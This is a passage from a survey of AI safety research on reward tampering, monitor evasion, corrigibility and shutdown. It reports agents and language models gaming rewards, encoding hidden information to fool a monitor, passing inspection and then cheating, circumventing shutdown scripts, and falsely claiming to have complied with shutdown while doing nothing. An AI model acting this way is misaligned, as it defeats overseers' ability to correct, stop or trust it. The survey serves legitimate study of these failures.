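A standard agent avoids the user, steps on the D tile once and pushes in both objects, earning a reward of 2 per step. The detour is worthwhile in any long episode. If it takes 20 steps, the agent gives up 20 units of reward from the rock and makes them back within 20 steps of putting both objects in place. The result scores 0 on the designers' measure (the middle row).

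*Current-reward-function optimisation* removes the agent's motive to tamper with its reward function. At each step, the agent imagines possible futures and scores them all with its current reward function, so switching to a function that gives higher rewards would not raise a future's score. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite their own code.

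The behaviour of such an agent depends on what it assumes about its own later choices. One version predicts that it will collect the diamond if the user changes the settings, and its current reward function scores the diamond at −1. It therefore avoids the user, leaves the settings alone and collects the rock. This agent has no motive to inflate its reward, but it has a motive to protect its reward function from correction. On the grid, the designers get −1 per step, which is worse than they get from the agent that tampers.

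The other version plans as though its current reward function will govern all its future actions, even though this may be false. Its plan doesn't account for changes to the reward function, so it has no reason to seek or prevent them. The user happens to stand on the direct route to the objects, so the agent walks over the user's tile on its way to the rock, receives the correction and collects the diamond instead. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would not go out of its way to be corrected and would collect the rock.

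Two further designs give the agent a reason to find out what the user wants. A *direct learning* agent tries to maximise the intended reward function, which it never sees, and treats the user's actions as evidence about that function. On the grid, it goes straight to the user and then collects the diamond. A *counterfactual* agent maximises the reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. If that policy is to walk to the user and stay there, the agent predicts that the user would have set D to +1, and collects the diamond.

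Direct-learning and counterfactual agents gain nothing by changing the goal they are trying to learn, but they do gain by learning it sooner. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might forcefully interrogate its user to do so. Direct learning also requires designers to specify how the user's behaviour relates to the user's goals. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. A counterfactual agent may ignore a correction that the user would not have made if the agent had followed the harmless policy.

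These results depend on assumptions shown explicitly in the diagrams. One is that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read the reward function, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate.

### Tampering with the inputs

A second grid shows how an agent can give itself false information. The agent sees only four tiles at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. It can step on a special tile to add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. A standard agent fills its view with four fake diamonds and walks to the goal.

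Current-reward-function optimisation does not help here, because the reward function never changes. One remedy is a reward function based on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed policy completes the task, such a function can be defined to give reward only while the agent follows that policy, so a tamper-proof reward function must exist. This argument is more of an existence proof than a design, since anyone who could write that function could program the policy directly.

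Bill Hibbard's more practical suggestion is to compute reward from what the agent believes about the world instead of from what its camera shows. An agent that has taped a fake diamond to its lens can predict that the diamond will stay in view wherever it looks. A good internal model will therefore not place a real diamond in the goal, and the agent will gain nothing from the fake.

Basing rewards on the agent's beliefs moves the problem to its internal model. The reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly, and retraining can change how the agent represents them. If the old model represents "90% likely to be in state 1" as (0.9, 0.1) and the retrained model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), the old reward function will reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that anticipates this has an incentive to keep its model from changing. Planning as though the current model will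 stay in use removes that incentive.

The designs can be combined. If the assumptions hold, an agent has no incentive for either kind of tampering when it scores futures with its current reward function, bases reward on its beliefs, and ignores future changes to that function or those beliefs. It can still pursue a badly specified goal, and Everitt and colleagues said that their designs do not help anyone write a good reward function.

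### Decoupled approval

Few of these designs were ready to use with neural networks. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned the 2017 idea of decoupled feedback into a training method. A supervisor scores actions by how good their long-term consequences are likely to be, and the agent learns to take the action with the highest score. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks the supervisor to score the other. Training then adjusts the probability of the scored action.

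Suppose an agent can work, which the supervisor scores at 1, or press a button, which the supervisor scores at 0 but which adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives at that step. The agent currently does each half the time. If it receives scores for the actions it carries out, working gets a score of 1 and pressing gets 10, so it learns to press. With decoupled approval, the agent chooses which action to ask about independently of which action it carries out, so it presses the button half the time whichever action it asks about. The bonus therefore adds 5 on average to both scores, making them 6 for working and 5 for pressing, and the agent learns to work.

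The general proof takes a few lines. Let π(k) be the probability that the policy gives to the action asked about, k. Because the agent draws its two actions independently, the bonus contributes

E[bonus] × E[∇ log π(k)]

to the expected update. The second factor is always zero, since the probabilities sum to 1 and cannot all rise together. The expected update is therefore the same as it would be without any corruption.

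All of this assumes that the bonus does not depend on the question. Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. For example, an action might persuade the supervisor that the same action is good, and decoupling is not guaranteed to prevent that. They could not drop the assumption altogether, because the 2017 theorem rules out learning under arbitrary corruption.

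They tested the method in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world that stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. The task was to collect small apples worth 1 each, then unlock a door and take a large apple worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback was ever off by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
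|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with feedback it could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Policy gradient methods, used in two of the rows, directly raise the probability of actions that score well. The detector failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

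Decoupling cut tampering by more than half, but the switch from standard training to approval had already produced most of the improvement. With approval, the agent is trained to maximize only its next score, so it has no incentive to travel to a block in order to tamper later. The comparison favors approval, however, because the scores came from a network that had already learned the task with incorruptible rewards, whereas human supervisors would make mistakes.

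### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

Google DeepMind's MONA (2025), the application of the control criterion introduced in the previous section, keeps the short-sighted agent and the far-sighted approval but drops the separate question. Farquhar and colleagues proved that this training yields the optimal long-run policy if the overseer's estimates of future usefulness are perfect. They also proved that if the estimates instead reflect how well some expert would do from each point onwards, the agent does at least as well as that expert. Both theorems measure success by the specified reward, so they show only that short-sighted training need not make an agent incompetent.

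The team also ran a test with loan applications. An agent built on Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to accept it. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The team constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

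With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent scored higher than it could have without knowing nationality, yet its average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. It had learned to hide applicants' nationality in its tone. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it described a Welsh applicant's debts as low and an English applicant's finances as worrying. When the team swapped the nationalities, its decisions changed. The MONA agent scored about as well as cash flow alone allows, and swapping nationalities had little effect on it.

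The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, is closer to the gridworlds of the earlier theory. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent can push in two boxes if it blocks the camera first. Using the team's released data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that a neural network trained in the ordinary way did this 91.5% of the time, while one trained with MONA never did and completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

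These results depend on what the approval is based on. In one variant of the loan test, the team based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the decision-maker finished the task. The agent went back to hiding nationality in its summaries, because this led to better outcomes and so to more approval. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a plan looks good without seeing how it turns out, which gives up a lot of useful information.

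Heath also replaced the perfect approval signal in Camera Dropbox with one that a model learned from examples. The best version never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence against learned approval, because these agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original.

### Whether trained agents aim at reward

All of this theory assumes agents that maximise something, usually reward. Alex Turner disputed that assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it during training. A network rewarded for fetching diamonds may therefore learn to fetch diamonds without seeking reward itself. If it never stumbled on tampering during training, tampering won't have been reinforced. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses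 getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward, and he sees no reason to expect this by default.

The argument correctly shows that a diagram can establish that tampering would benefit an agent, but not that training will produce an agent that notices this. Everitt and colleagues accepted part of this when they wrote that such incentives matter mainly for systems capable enough to act on them. The objection applies less to their positive results, because a design that removes the benefit of tampering removes one reason to tamper, whatever an agent turns out to want.

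Others replied that Turner's claim covers too few systems. In 2023 he clarified in a note that his post concerns model-free policy gradient methods, which learn without planning through a model of the world. The writer Gwern argued that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise reward, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post that asked for proofs on either side. The clearest case is agents that search over predicted futures and score them by reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites an analysis by Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne of an advanced agent that intervenes in how its own reward is provided.

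Uesato and colleagues had already answered a version of the objection in 2020. They analysed which way each training update pushes a policy, without assuming that the agent has any goal. With ordinary feedback, the updates favour tampering as soon as the agent tries it, as Turner's account also predicts. The disagreement is therefore about how often agents will try tampering, and whether they will generalise from particular tricks to a broader pursuit of reward.

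Experiments show that simple agents can tamper with their reward instead of doing the task. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), all 80 agents that could tamper did so, and only 2 of them solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 in matching groups that could not tamper. When tampering became more expensive, the median number of tampering presses fell from 38.6 to zero. REALab's approval agents fit Turner's picture better, since they threw a block when they came across one and then went back to collecting apples. Later researchers tried to measure directly whether language models come to pursue reward as such, which is a separate empirical question.

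### Tampering by language models

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) was an early test of reward tampering in language models. Carson Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game, beginning with flattery. They then gave the models access to the code that computed their reward, which they had not done in training. Editing that code is tampering with the reward function in the strict sense. DailyAI's *AI models can cheat, lie, and game the system for rewards* reports that a model edited it to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14%, and hid the edit in seven.

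Even that small number may overstate the problem. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Sycophancy to subterfuge* read the samples and found most of them benign. The reward file contained only a function that always returned −10, and the model typically noticed, correctly, that this looked wrong. However, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that neither retraining the models to stop gaming tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour, though it also considers the training conditions artificial.

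In the MONA experiments a year later, ordinary training normally led to cheating. The loan agent used nationality to exceed the 70% that cash flow allows, and the programming agent wrote easy tests and then passed them. Neither agent edited its reward code, but the programming agent helped set the standard for its own reward. The contrast with Anthropic's 0.14% most likely arose because the MONA agents were rewarded for cheating throughout training, while Anthropic's models had to generalise from milder tricks. The theory describes what training rewards, so it applies well to the MONA agents but much less to Anthropic's models.

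By 2026, researchers were also concerned about agents that modify their own software. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites earlier findings that agents had disabled checks, leaked answers or falsified measurements. If an agent can also rewrite the code that runs and tests it, every later version may inherit a successful cheat. The grid with the D and R tiles is a simple model of the same danger.

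### Who employed the theorists

The research began as a joint project between the Australian National University (ANU) and DeepMind. On the 2017 paper, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter listed only ANU, where Everitt completed his doctorate in 2018, while Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg listed DeepMind. An Australian Research Council grant paid for part of the work. By the 2021 version of the reward tampering paper, Everitt and Hutter each listed both institutions. The affiliations do not show how Hutter divided his time or who paid for his share. Uesato and colleagues cite the 2019 version as the work of Everitt and Hutter alone, so Krakovna and Ramana Kumar probably joined for the revision.

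DeepMind researchers developed the training methods themselves. The decoupled approval paper has six authors, including Legg and Everitt, and all six gave DeepMind as their address. MONA has seven, all of whom worked at Google DeepMind. They thanked Everitt, who was not a co-author, for conversations about applying causal diagrams to their method.

None of these papers reports that a deployed system used its methods. The decoupled approval agents collected apples in a simulation, and Farquhar and colleagues recommended closer monitoring for 2025 models before any use of MONA. For existing training, they concluded that developers who reward a model for satisfying a monitor should not also train it on long-run outcomes unless they are willing to tolerate hidden reasoning.

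## Interruption and corrigibility theory at DeepMind

A corrigible system accepts correction, modification or shutdown by the people responsible for it. One of the agents in the reward tampering theory does the opposite and avoids its user, because the user would correct its reward function. DeepMind researchers have published theory on corrigibility since 2016, but the problem came from outside the labs.

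### The problem as posed in 2015

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argued in *Corrigibility* that an agent pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can usually achieve more of the goal by continuing to run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, supported the research, and no frontier lab funded it. Three of the four authors worked at MIRI, and the fourth, Stuart Armstrong, was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

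They studied a small version of the problem. An agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts once more. They wanted a utility function that would lead the agent to:

- shut down if someone presses the button;
- do nothing to prevent the press;
- do nothing to cause it;
- build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands;
- otherwise pursue its normal goal.

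The obvious design gives the agent its normal utility if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 from its work. If shutting down earns 2, the agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed, for instance by deceiving the programmers. If shutting down earns 20, it will try to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something alarming. A reward of 10 removes both motives, but only while the agent still expects 10 from its work.

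Armstrong's *utility indifference* keeps adjusting an agent's reward so that it always expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses its shutdown button. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent shuts down on command and won't sacrifice anything just to change the chance that someone presses the button. But it also won't sacrifice anything to keep the button working. For example, if it were writing software for heavy machinery, it would leave out the code that responds to a shutdown command whenever this saved any effort.

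The agent also has an odd incentive to have its button pressed when it is unlucky. Suppose a coin toss will give it a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so its expected utility is 5 if it only watches. If it instead builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The agent's expected utility without a press is then 10, and its compensation for a press rises to match. It builds the arm because it then gets 10 either way.

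The five conditions are still a standard definition of corrigibility, and Nayebi (2026) restates them. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) found little progress since 2015 toward goals that are both useful and corrigible.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) addresses the narrower question of how designers can make sure that an agent doesn't learn to avoid or seek interruptions when a person sometimes has to stop it during learning. The paper assumes that the reward function is correct.

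Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it in, so the trip earns nothing. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 on average, which gives the robot a reason to stay inside and sort, although its designers set the rewards to favour carrying boxes in.

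Orseau and Armstrong's main idea was to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its environment. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

- a rule, I, that gives the probability of calling for an interruption in each situation;
- an interruption policy that the agent then has to follow, such as going back indoors;
- a number θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect once someone calls for it.

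At each step, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ × I and its own policy otherwise. θ has to start below 1 because a robot stopped on every trip would never learn the reward for carrying a box.

An agent is *safely interruptible* if, for every rule and every interruption policy, θ can rise to 1 on some schedule that still lets the agent's own policy become optimal for a world without interruptions. Such an agent eventually acts as though nobody will stop it again, however often people have stopped it before.

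Whether an algorithm qualifies can depend on one term in its update. Q-learning and Sarsa both revise their estimate of an action's future reward towards

reward now + discount factor × estimate for the next action.

Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes there, even when an interruption forces that action.

This example treats each trip or sorted box as one task and ignores discounting and later tasks. Once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and the forced return is worth 0. Q-learning assigns going outside the larger value, 1. Sarsa averages the two outcomes, which are equally likely, and assigns it ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5.

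| Algorithm | Estimate for going outside | Estimate for sorting | What the robot learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either, without interruptions | 1 | 0.6 | Fetch |
| Q-learning, interrupted half the time | 1 | 0.6 | Fetch |
| Sarsa, interrupted half the time | 0.5 | 0.6 | Sort |

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that standard Sarsa is not. They repaired Sarsa by having it update on an action drawn from its own policy, even when an interruption forces a different one. The result depends on how the designers record the interruption. If they logged the rain stop as an ordinary trip that earned nothing, Q-learning would also learn that trips are worth 0.5.

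Orseau and Armstrong proved that the policy that earns the most reward under interruption is not, in general, safely interruptible, so making an agent safely interruptible can reduce its reward. In their example, a Q-learning robot, which is safely interruptible, keeps walking into the rain and averages a reward of 0.5 per task, while a Sarsa robot averages 0.6 by staying inside.

The guarantee also holds only in the limit, and θ may rise slowly. One schedule they proved sufficient is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t is the number of steps and c is at most 1. With c = 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps, which is a lot for an emergency stop. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so they don't cover irreversible accidents, which are probably the best reason to have a stop button.

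A further theorem drops that assumption and covers an idealised agent that no computer could run, which learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. Orseau and Armstrong offered it as a counterexample to the view that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. They left open whether policy-search methods, including the policy gradient methods that developers commonly use to train language models, can be made safely interruptible.

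### Agents whose actions someone else changes

Five years later, Langlois and Everitt generalised the question in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021). They added one component to the Markov decision process, a function that gives the probability of each action actually happening, given the state and the agent's whole policy. An ordinary agent's actions go through unchanged, but the function can also describe an off-switch, a safety filter, a damaged motor, or a supervisor who inspects the policy before letting it run.

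In this setting, the policy an agent learns depends on the equation its algorithm solves. Q-learning converges to the best policy for a world where nobody changes its actions, if it keeps trying every action in every state. So does "virtual" Sarsa, which updates on actions drawn from its own policy, as in Orseau and Armstrong's repair. "Empirical" Sarsa updates on the actions actually taken, so it accounts for future changes but not for a change to its current action. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those that score well, account for all such changes. Langlois and Everitt used influence diagrams to show that empirical Sarsa can have an incentive to steer towards states with less oversight, and that evolution strategies can also have an incentive to shape the policy itself to get past a check.

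They tested this in a small environment where the agent chooses between a simulated and a real task, then either does the task properly or exploits a flaw in the reward. Proper work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation, and aborts the task with a penalty of 3 if the policy exploits the flaw there. They also used two grid tasks, one where the agent can disable its off-switch and another where it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves become random.

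| Algorithm | Learned behaviour under oversight | Reward | Disables off-switch? | Drinks whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Chooses the real task, tries to cheat, gets caught | −3 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses the simulation and cheats there | 1 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Behaves well in simulation, cheats in reality | 3 | Yes | No |

All 100 training runs of each algorithm produced the behaviour in the second column. The off-switch results were less consistent, and individual runs of virtual Sarsa went back and forth between strategies.

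Evolution strategies found a policy that passes inspection and then cheats, though no one designed it to deceive. Langlois and Everitt considered Q-learning arguably preferable here despite its low reward, because its failure shows the supervisor that the reward function has a flaw. The drawback, seen in the whisky experiment, is that an algorithm that ignores interference from its supervisor also ignores damage it does to itself. Designers can make an algorithm ignore the interference but avoid the damage only if they decide in advance which kinds of interference to record as part of the environment.

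The experiments also corrected an earlier explanation by Jan Leike and colleagues, who had suggested that Q-learning ignores interruptions because it is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn about one policy while following another. Virtual Sarsa also ignores interruptions, even though it is on-policy.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, returned to the larger problem from 2015. In their model an agent first makes a decision that may influence a person, the person may then ask it to shut down, and the agent makes a second decision about whether to comply. They call a policy *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

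- **Obedience.** A request always leads to shutdown, of the agent and of any subagents it has created. This has to be true even for requests that the person would not normally make.
- **Vigilance.** The person always asks for shutdown when, on the information they have, letting the agent continue would be worse in expectation than stopping it.
- **Caution.** Shutting the agent down would not leave the person worse off on average than a neutral baseline of zero. Otherwise an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

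Together these guarantee that the agent's expected benefit to the person is at least zero. Whatever the person observes, either continuing is at least as good as stopping, or a vigilant person asks the agent to stop and it obeys. The result is therefore never worse in expectation than shutdown, and caution ensures that the average value of shutdown is at least zero.

In the running example, half of a chatbot's users value the conversation at 1, the other half value it at −1, and shutdown is worth 0. A chatbot that obeys its users without confusing them yields ½ on average. Another chatbot might confuse users into asking for the opposite of what they want, and then disobey. It shuts down for the right users, but only because it has guessed their wishes correctly. If those users came to care only about being obeyed, it would score −1. Carey and Everitt proved that the agent's obedience and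 its users' vigilance are necessary and sufficient for it to remain no worse than shutdown when users change their minds, as long as the change doesn't make them less vigilant.

Vigilance is a demanding condition because it depends on the person as much as the agent and must hold with probability one. A tired supervisor who misses a single bad plan breaks the guarantee. Vigilance also does not rule out all manipulation. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

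They compared earlier designs under these definitions. Utility indifference meets a weaker version only if every policy the agent might choose leaves it able to obey. Jessica Taylor's *causal indifference* scores a policy in a world with a shutdown request and a world without one, ignoring the agent's influence over which occurs. This gives the agent a reason to build machinery that stops on command, but no reason to keep people properly informed. In a third design, the agent learns what the person wants and treats a shutdown request as evidence of it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) had shown that programmers' errors in the agent's model of human preferences can remove its reason to obey.

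Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises a task reward subject to the three conditions. It works by definition, but two of the conditions, vigilance and caution, refer to the person's true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledged that designers who had that function could maximise it directly and would have much less need for instructions. The paper is therefore more useful as a specification than as a method. It describes what techniques such as debate between AI advisers or lie detection would have to achieve.

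### Oxford's part and the press

Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Armstrong wrote the 2016 paper together. Armstrong listed the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI as his affiliations, and MIRI (2016) called him a research associate. The Future of Humanity Institute described him as its Alexander Tamas Fellow, and the paper thanks Tamas, so Tamas, a private donor, probably funded Armstrong's share of the work.

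The problem came from Armstrong at Oxford, who had written about utility indifference in 2010 and co-authored the 2015 paper. The 2016 paper presents forced behaviour as an alternative to his compensatory rewards. Orseau had published on the limits of idealised learning agents, the subject of the paper's last theorem. Later papers also involved both DeepMind and academic researchers. Eric Langlois listed affiliations with DeepMind, the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI centre, and had a Canadian government grant. Carey was in Oxford's statistics department when he wrote the 2023 paper with Everitt.

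Orseau and Armstrong assumed that a working "big red button" for AI exists, and asked what an agent learns when people use it. The phrase comes from their paper's abstract. News reports in June 2016 described the result as a "big red button" or "kill switch", but Orseau and Armstrong did not design one.

### Agents that plan around the off-switch

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, described interruptibility as a subproblem of corrigibility concerned with what an agent learns from interruptions. An agent could also infer from general knowledge that shutdown would stop it from finishing a task. It might then plan to avoid shutdown even if no one had ever interrupted it, and the theorem about Q-learning would not rule this out.

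Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote the 2017 corruption paper at DeepMind, and János Kramár published a theorem in 2023 on when to expect a trained agent to avoid shutdown. It concerns an agent that reaches a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Any reward function that favours shutdown has a counterpart in which the reward for being shut down is swapped with the reward for some other state that the agent can keep revisiting. If the agent is patient enough, the counterpart favours carrying on. Both functions fit the training equally well if it never covered these states. When there are many such states, most of the functions that fit the training favour carrying on.

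Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to the assumption that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. He writes that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. This is a fair criticism of the theorem as a forecast, since modern models do generalise. He also argues that an urgent request to stop should persuade an agent that continuing is dangerous. Carey's 2017 result is a problem for this argument, because an agent with the wrong model of human preferences may draw the wrong conclusion from the request.

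Experiments on language models give more direct evidence. Thorstad describes one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which 13 models worked through maths problems and then learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the script in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

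Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded in 2025 that the models were confused about priorities. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared in three leading models when the team also explained how to comply, even when the prompt said that a more capable system would replace them. Thorstad adds that the experiment used one harmless task and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model.

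These replies are strong evidence against a survival instinct, but the theory does not assume one. The agent in the 2015 paper resists shutdown to complete its task, which is also the simplest explanation of what the models did. The results with clearer prompts are reassuring for cases where developers give an explicit shutdown instruction, because they show that these models rank that instruction above their task, which an agent with one fixed goal would not do.

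Two larger studies from late 2026 suggest that resistance to shutdown is uncommon in ordinary work but still occurs. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of coding tasks and gave seven models a tool to check whether a request was genuine. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of the time across three sets of tasks. Some verified the request and continued anyway, often writing that they wanted to finish.

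Without the checking tool, Qwen 3.8 27B ignored 47.5% of genuine shutdown requests on one set of tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored only 4%. But when the researchers hid fake shutdown requests in the data the models were reading, Gemini stopped for 26 of 32 and Qwen for none. Orseau and Armstrong had specified that an agent should be interruptible only in the ways its designers chose. They assumed in their mathematics that the agent could recognise those ways, but recognising them is much of the difficulty for a language model.

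Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SurvAIval*, found much higher rates than Biyani and colleagues did. They had a simulated person hand an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept deletion or give up access to a system. Across 15 models, agents acted to preserve themselves in 26.4% of episodes, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap between the studies is less surprising given that Biyani and colleagues gave a direct order, whereas Zhang and colleagues left the choice to the agent, usually under conditions chosen to encourage resistance. Zhang and colleagues also counted arguing, stalling and handing the decision back to the person as self-preservation, though handing it back can be reasonable.

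Like Carey and Everitt, Zhang and colleagues define the property by what an agent does, whatever its motive. In 43% of the self-preservation cases, the agent appeared to comply in the conversation, but the tool log showed that it had never taken the step it promised to take or claimed to have taken. Someone reading only the conversation would have no reason to ask again, so these agents undermined vigilance and also failed at obedience.

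## DeepMind's theorems on agents and world models

The theory of incentives, tampering and shutdown starts with a system already identified as an agent, and usually assumes that the agent can predict the effects of its actions. Between 2022 and 2025, Tom Everitt, Jonathan Richens and others at DeepMind examined both assumptions. They proposed a test for whether a system is an agent, and proved that agents with certain broad abilities must have learned a *world model*, an internal representation of how their environment responds to actions.

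### A test for agency

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that blocks a pipe would not change size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

In their example, a mouse in the middle of an icy row of three squares chooses to go left or right. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. An experimenter changes one of these probabilities, gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change, and watches what it does.

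| Situation | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Mouse's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3 | 0.7 | Right |
| Cheese on the right with probability 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Left |
| Mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Left |

A clockwork mouse that always turned right would get the cheese just as often in the original situation, but it would fail the test because it would keep turning right in the other two.

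The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants by making its chance of cheese independent of where it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adjust to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues proved that a procedure built from such experiments recovers the correct influence diagram under several assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and that the experimenter can change every relationship in the system. When two agents have the same utility, the procedure can incorrectly represent them as one agent.

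Whether a system counts as an agent depends on what we include in it. If a heater started to cool the room, an existing thermostat would not adapt, but its designers would have built a different one had they known. The thermostat therefore counts as an agent only together with its design process. Similarly, the process of training a policy by reinforcement learning counts as an agent, while the finished policy generally does not. This is awkward for safety, because companies deploy the finished policy. A language model may be an exception, since a user can tell it about a change in its environment and it may then act differently without retraining.

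The test helps settle disputes about influence diagrams, including one Paul Christiano raised about how to draw a system that learns to estimate rewards. In his example, a "critic" estimates the reward of each action and an "actor" uses those estimates to choose what to do. Both count as agents under the test, so a diagram that treats only the critic as an agent is wrong, though a coarser diagram that treats the pair as a single agent is accurate.

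Kenton and colleagues also found a problem in DeepMind's earlier proposal to reward a recommender for predicted clicks. If the predictions come from data on past users, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predictions and, through them, the recommender's policy. Under the 2022 definition, the recommender would count as influencing people in a goal-directed way, although the original diagram shows no such incentive. Graphical incentive analysis is therefore reliable only if nothing in the system but the agents' decision rules adapts this way.

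The test still depends on some modelling choices. For example, if an analyst leaves the agent's real utility out of the diagram, the procedure labels the causes of that utility as the goal.

### Agents that adapt to change

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model, because the world is its own best model. People often cite the good regulator theorem of 1970 against this view, as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. But the "model" in that theorem can be a policy that takes the same action in every state.

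Richens and Everitt proved a more informative result in 2024. It has four main assumptions:

- The agent makes one decision, which doesn't affect anything else that matters to its utility. Diagnosing a patient qualifies, but steering a robot doesn't.
- No single policy is best whatever the environment is like.
- The agent does well after any *local intervention*, which changes a variable without reference to the others, for instance by fixing its value. It also does well after any random mixture of such interventions.
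- The agent knows which intervention has occurred.

If the agent is optimal, its policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects its utility. This is true for almost all environments, since the exceptions need finely tuned numbers. If the agent's expected utility can fall short of the best possible by up to δ, each recovered probability P′ satisfies

|P′ − P| ≤ γ(δ),

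where P is the true probability, γ(0) = 0, and γ grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The recovered graph may then leave out weak causal links. A companion theorem shows that an approximately correct causal model is also enough for an agent to do well after such changes.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a diagnostic system scores 1 for correctly judging whether a patient is infected and 0 otherwise. On a ward where everyone has taken a certain drug, 20% of patients are infected. An observer can infer this figure from the system's choices.

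The observer tells the system that a patient comes from this ward with probability q, and otherwise from a group in which everyone is infected. The answer "infected" is right with probability 0.2q + (1 − q), and "not infected" with probability 0.8q. These probabilities are equal when q is 0.625, so an optimal system switches answers there. The observer sees the switch and calculates the infection rate as 1 − 1/(2q) = 0.2. With δ = 0.05, the switch could come anywhere between 0.594 and 0.656, which gives estimates from 0.16 to 0.24.

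If the same method gives 70% for a ward where nobody has taken the drug, the drug must affect infection. The full proof works backwards from the utility in this way, one variable at a time.
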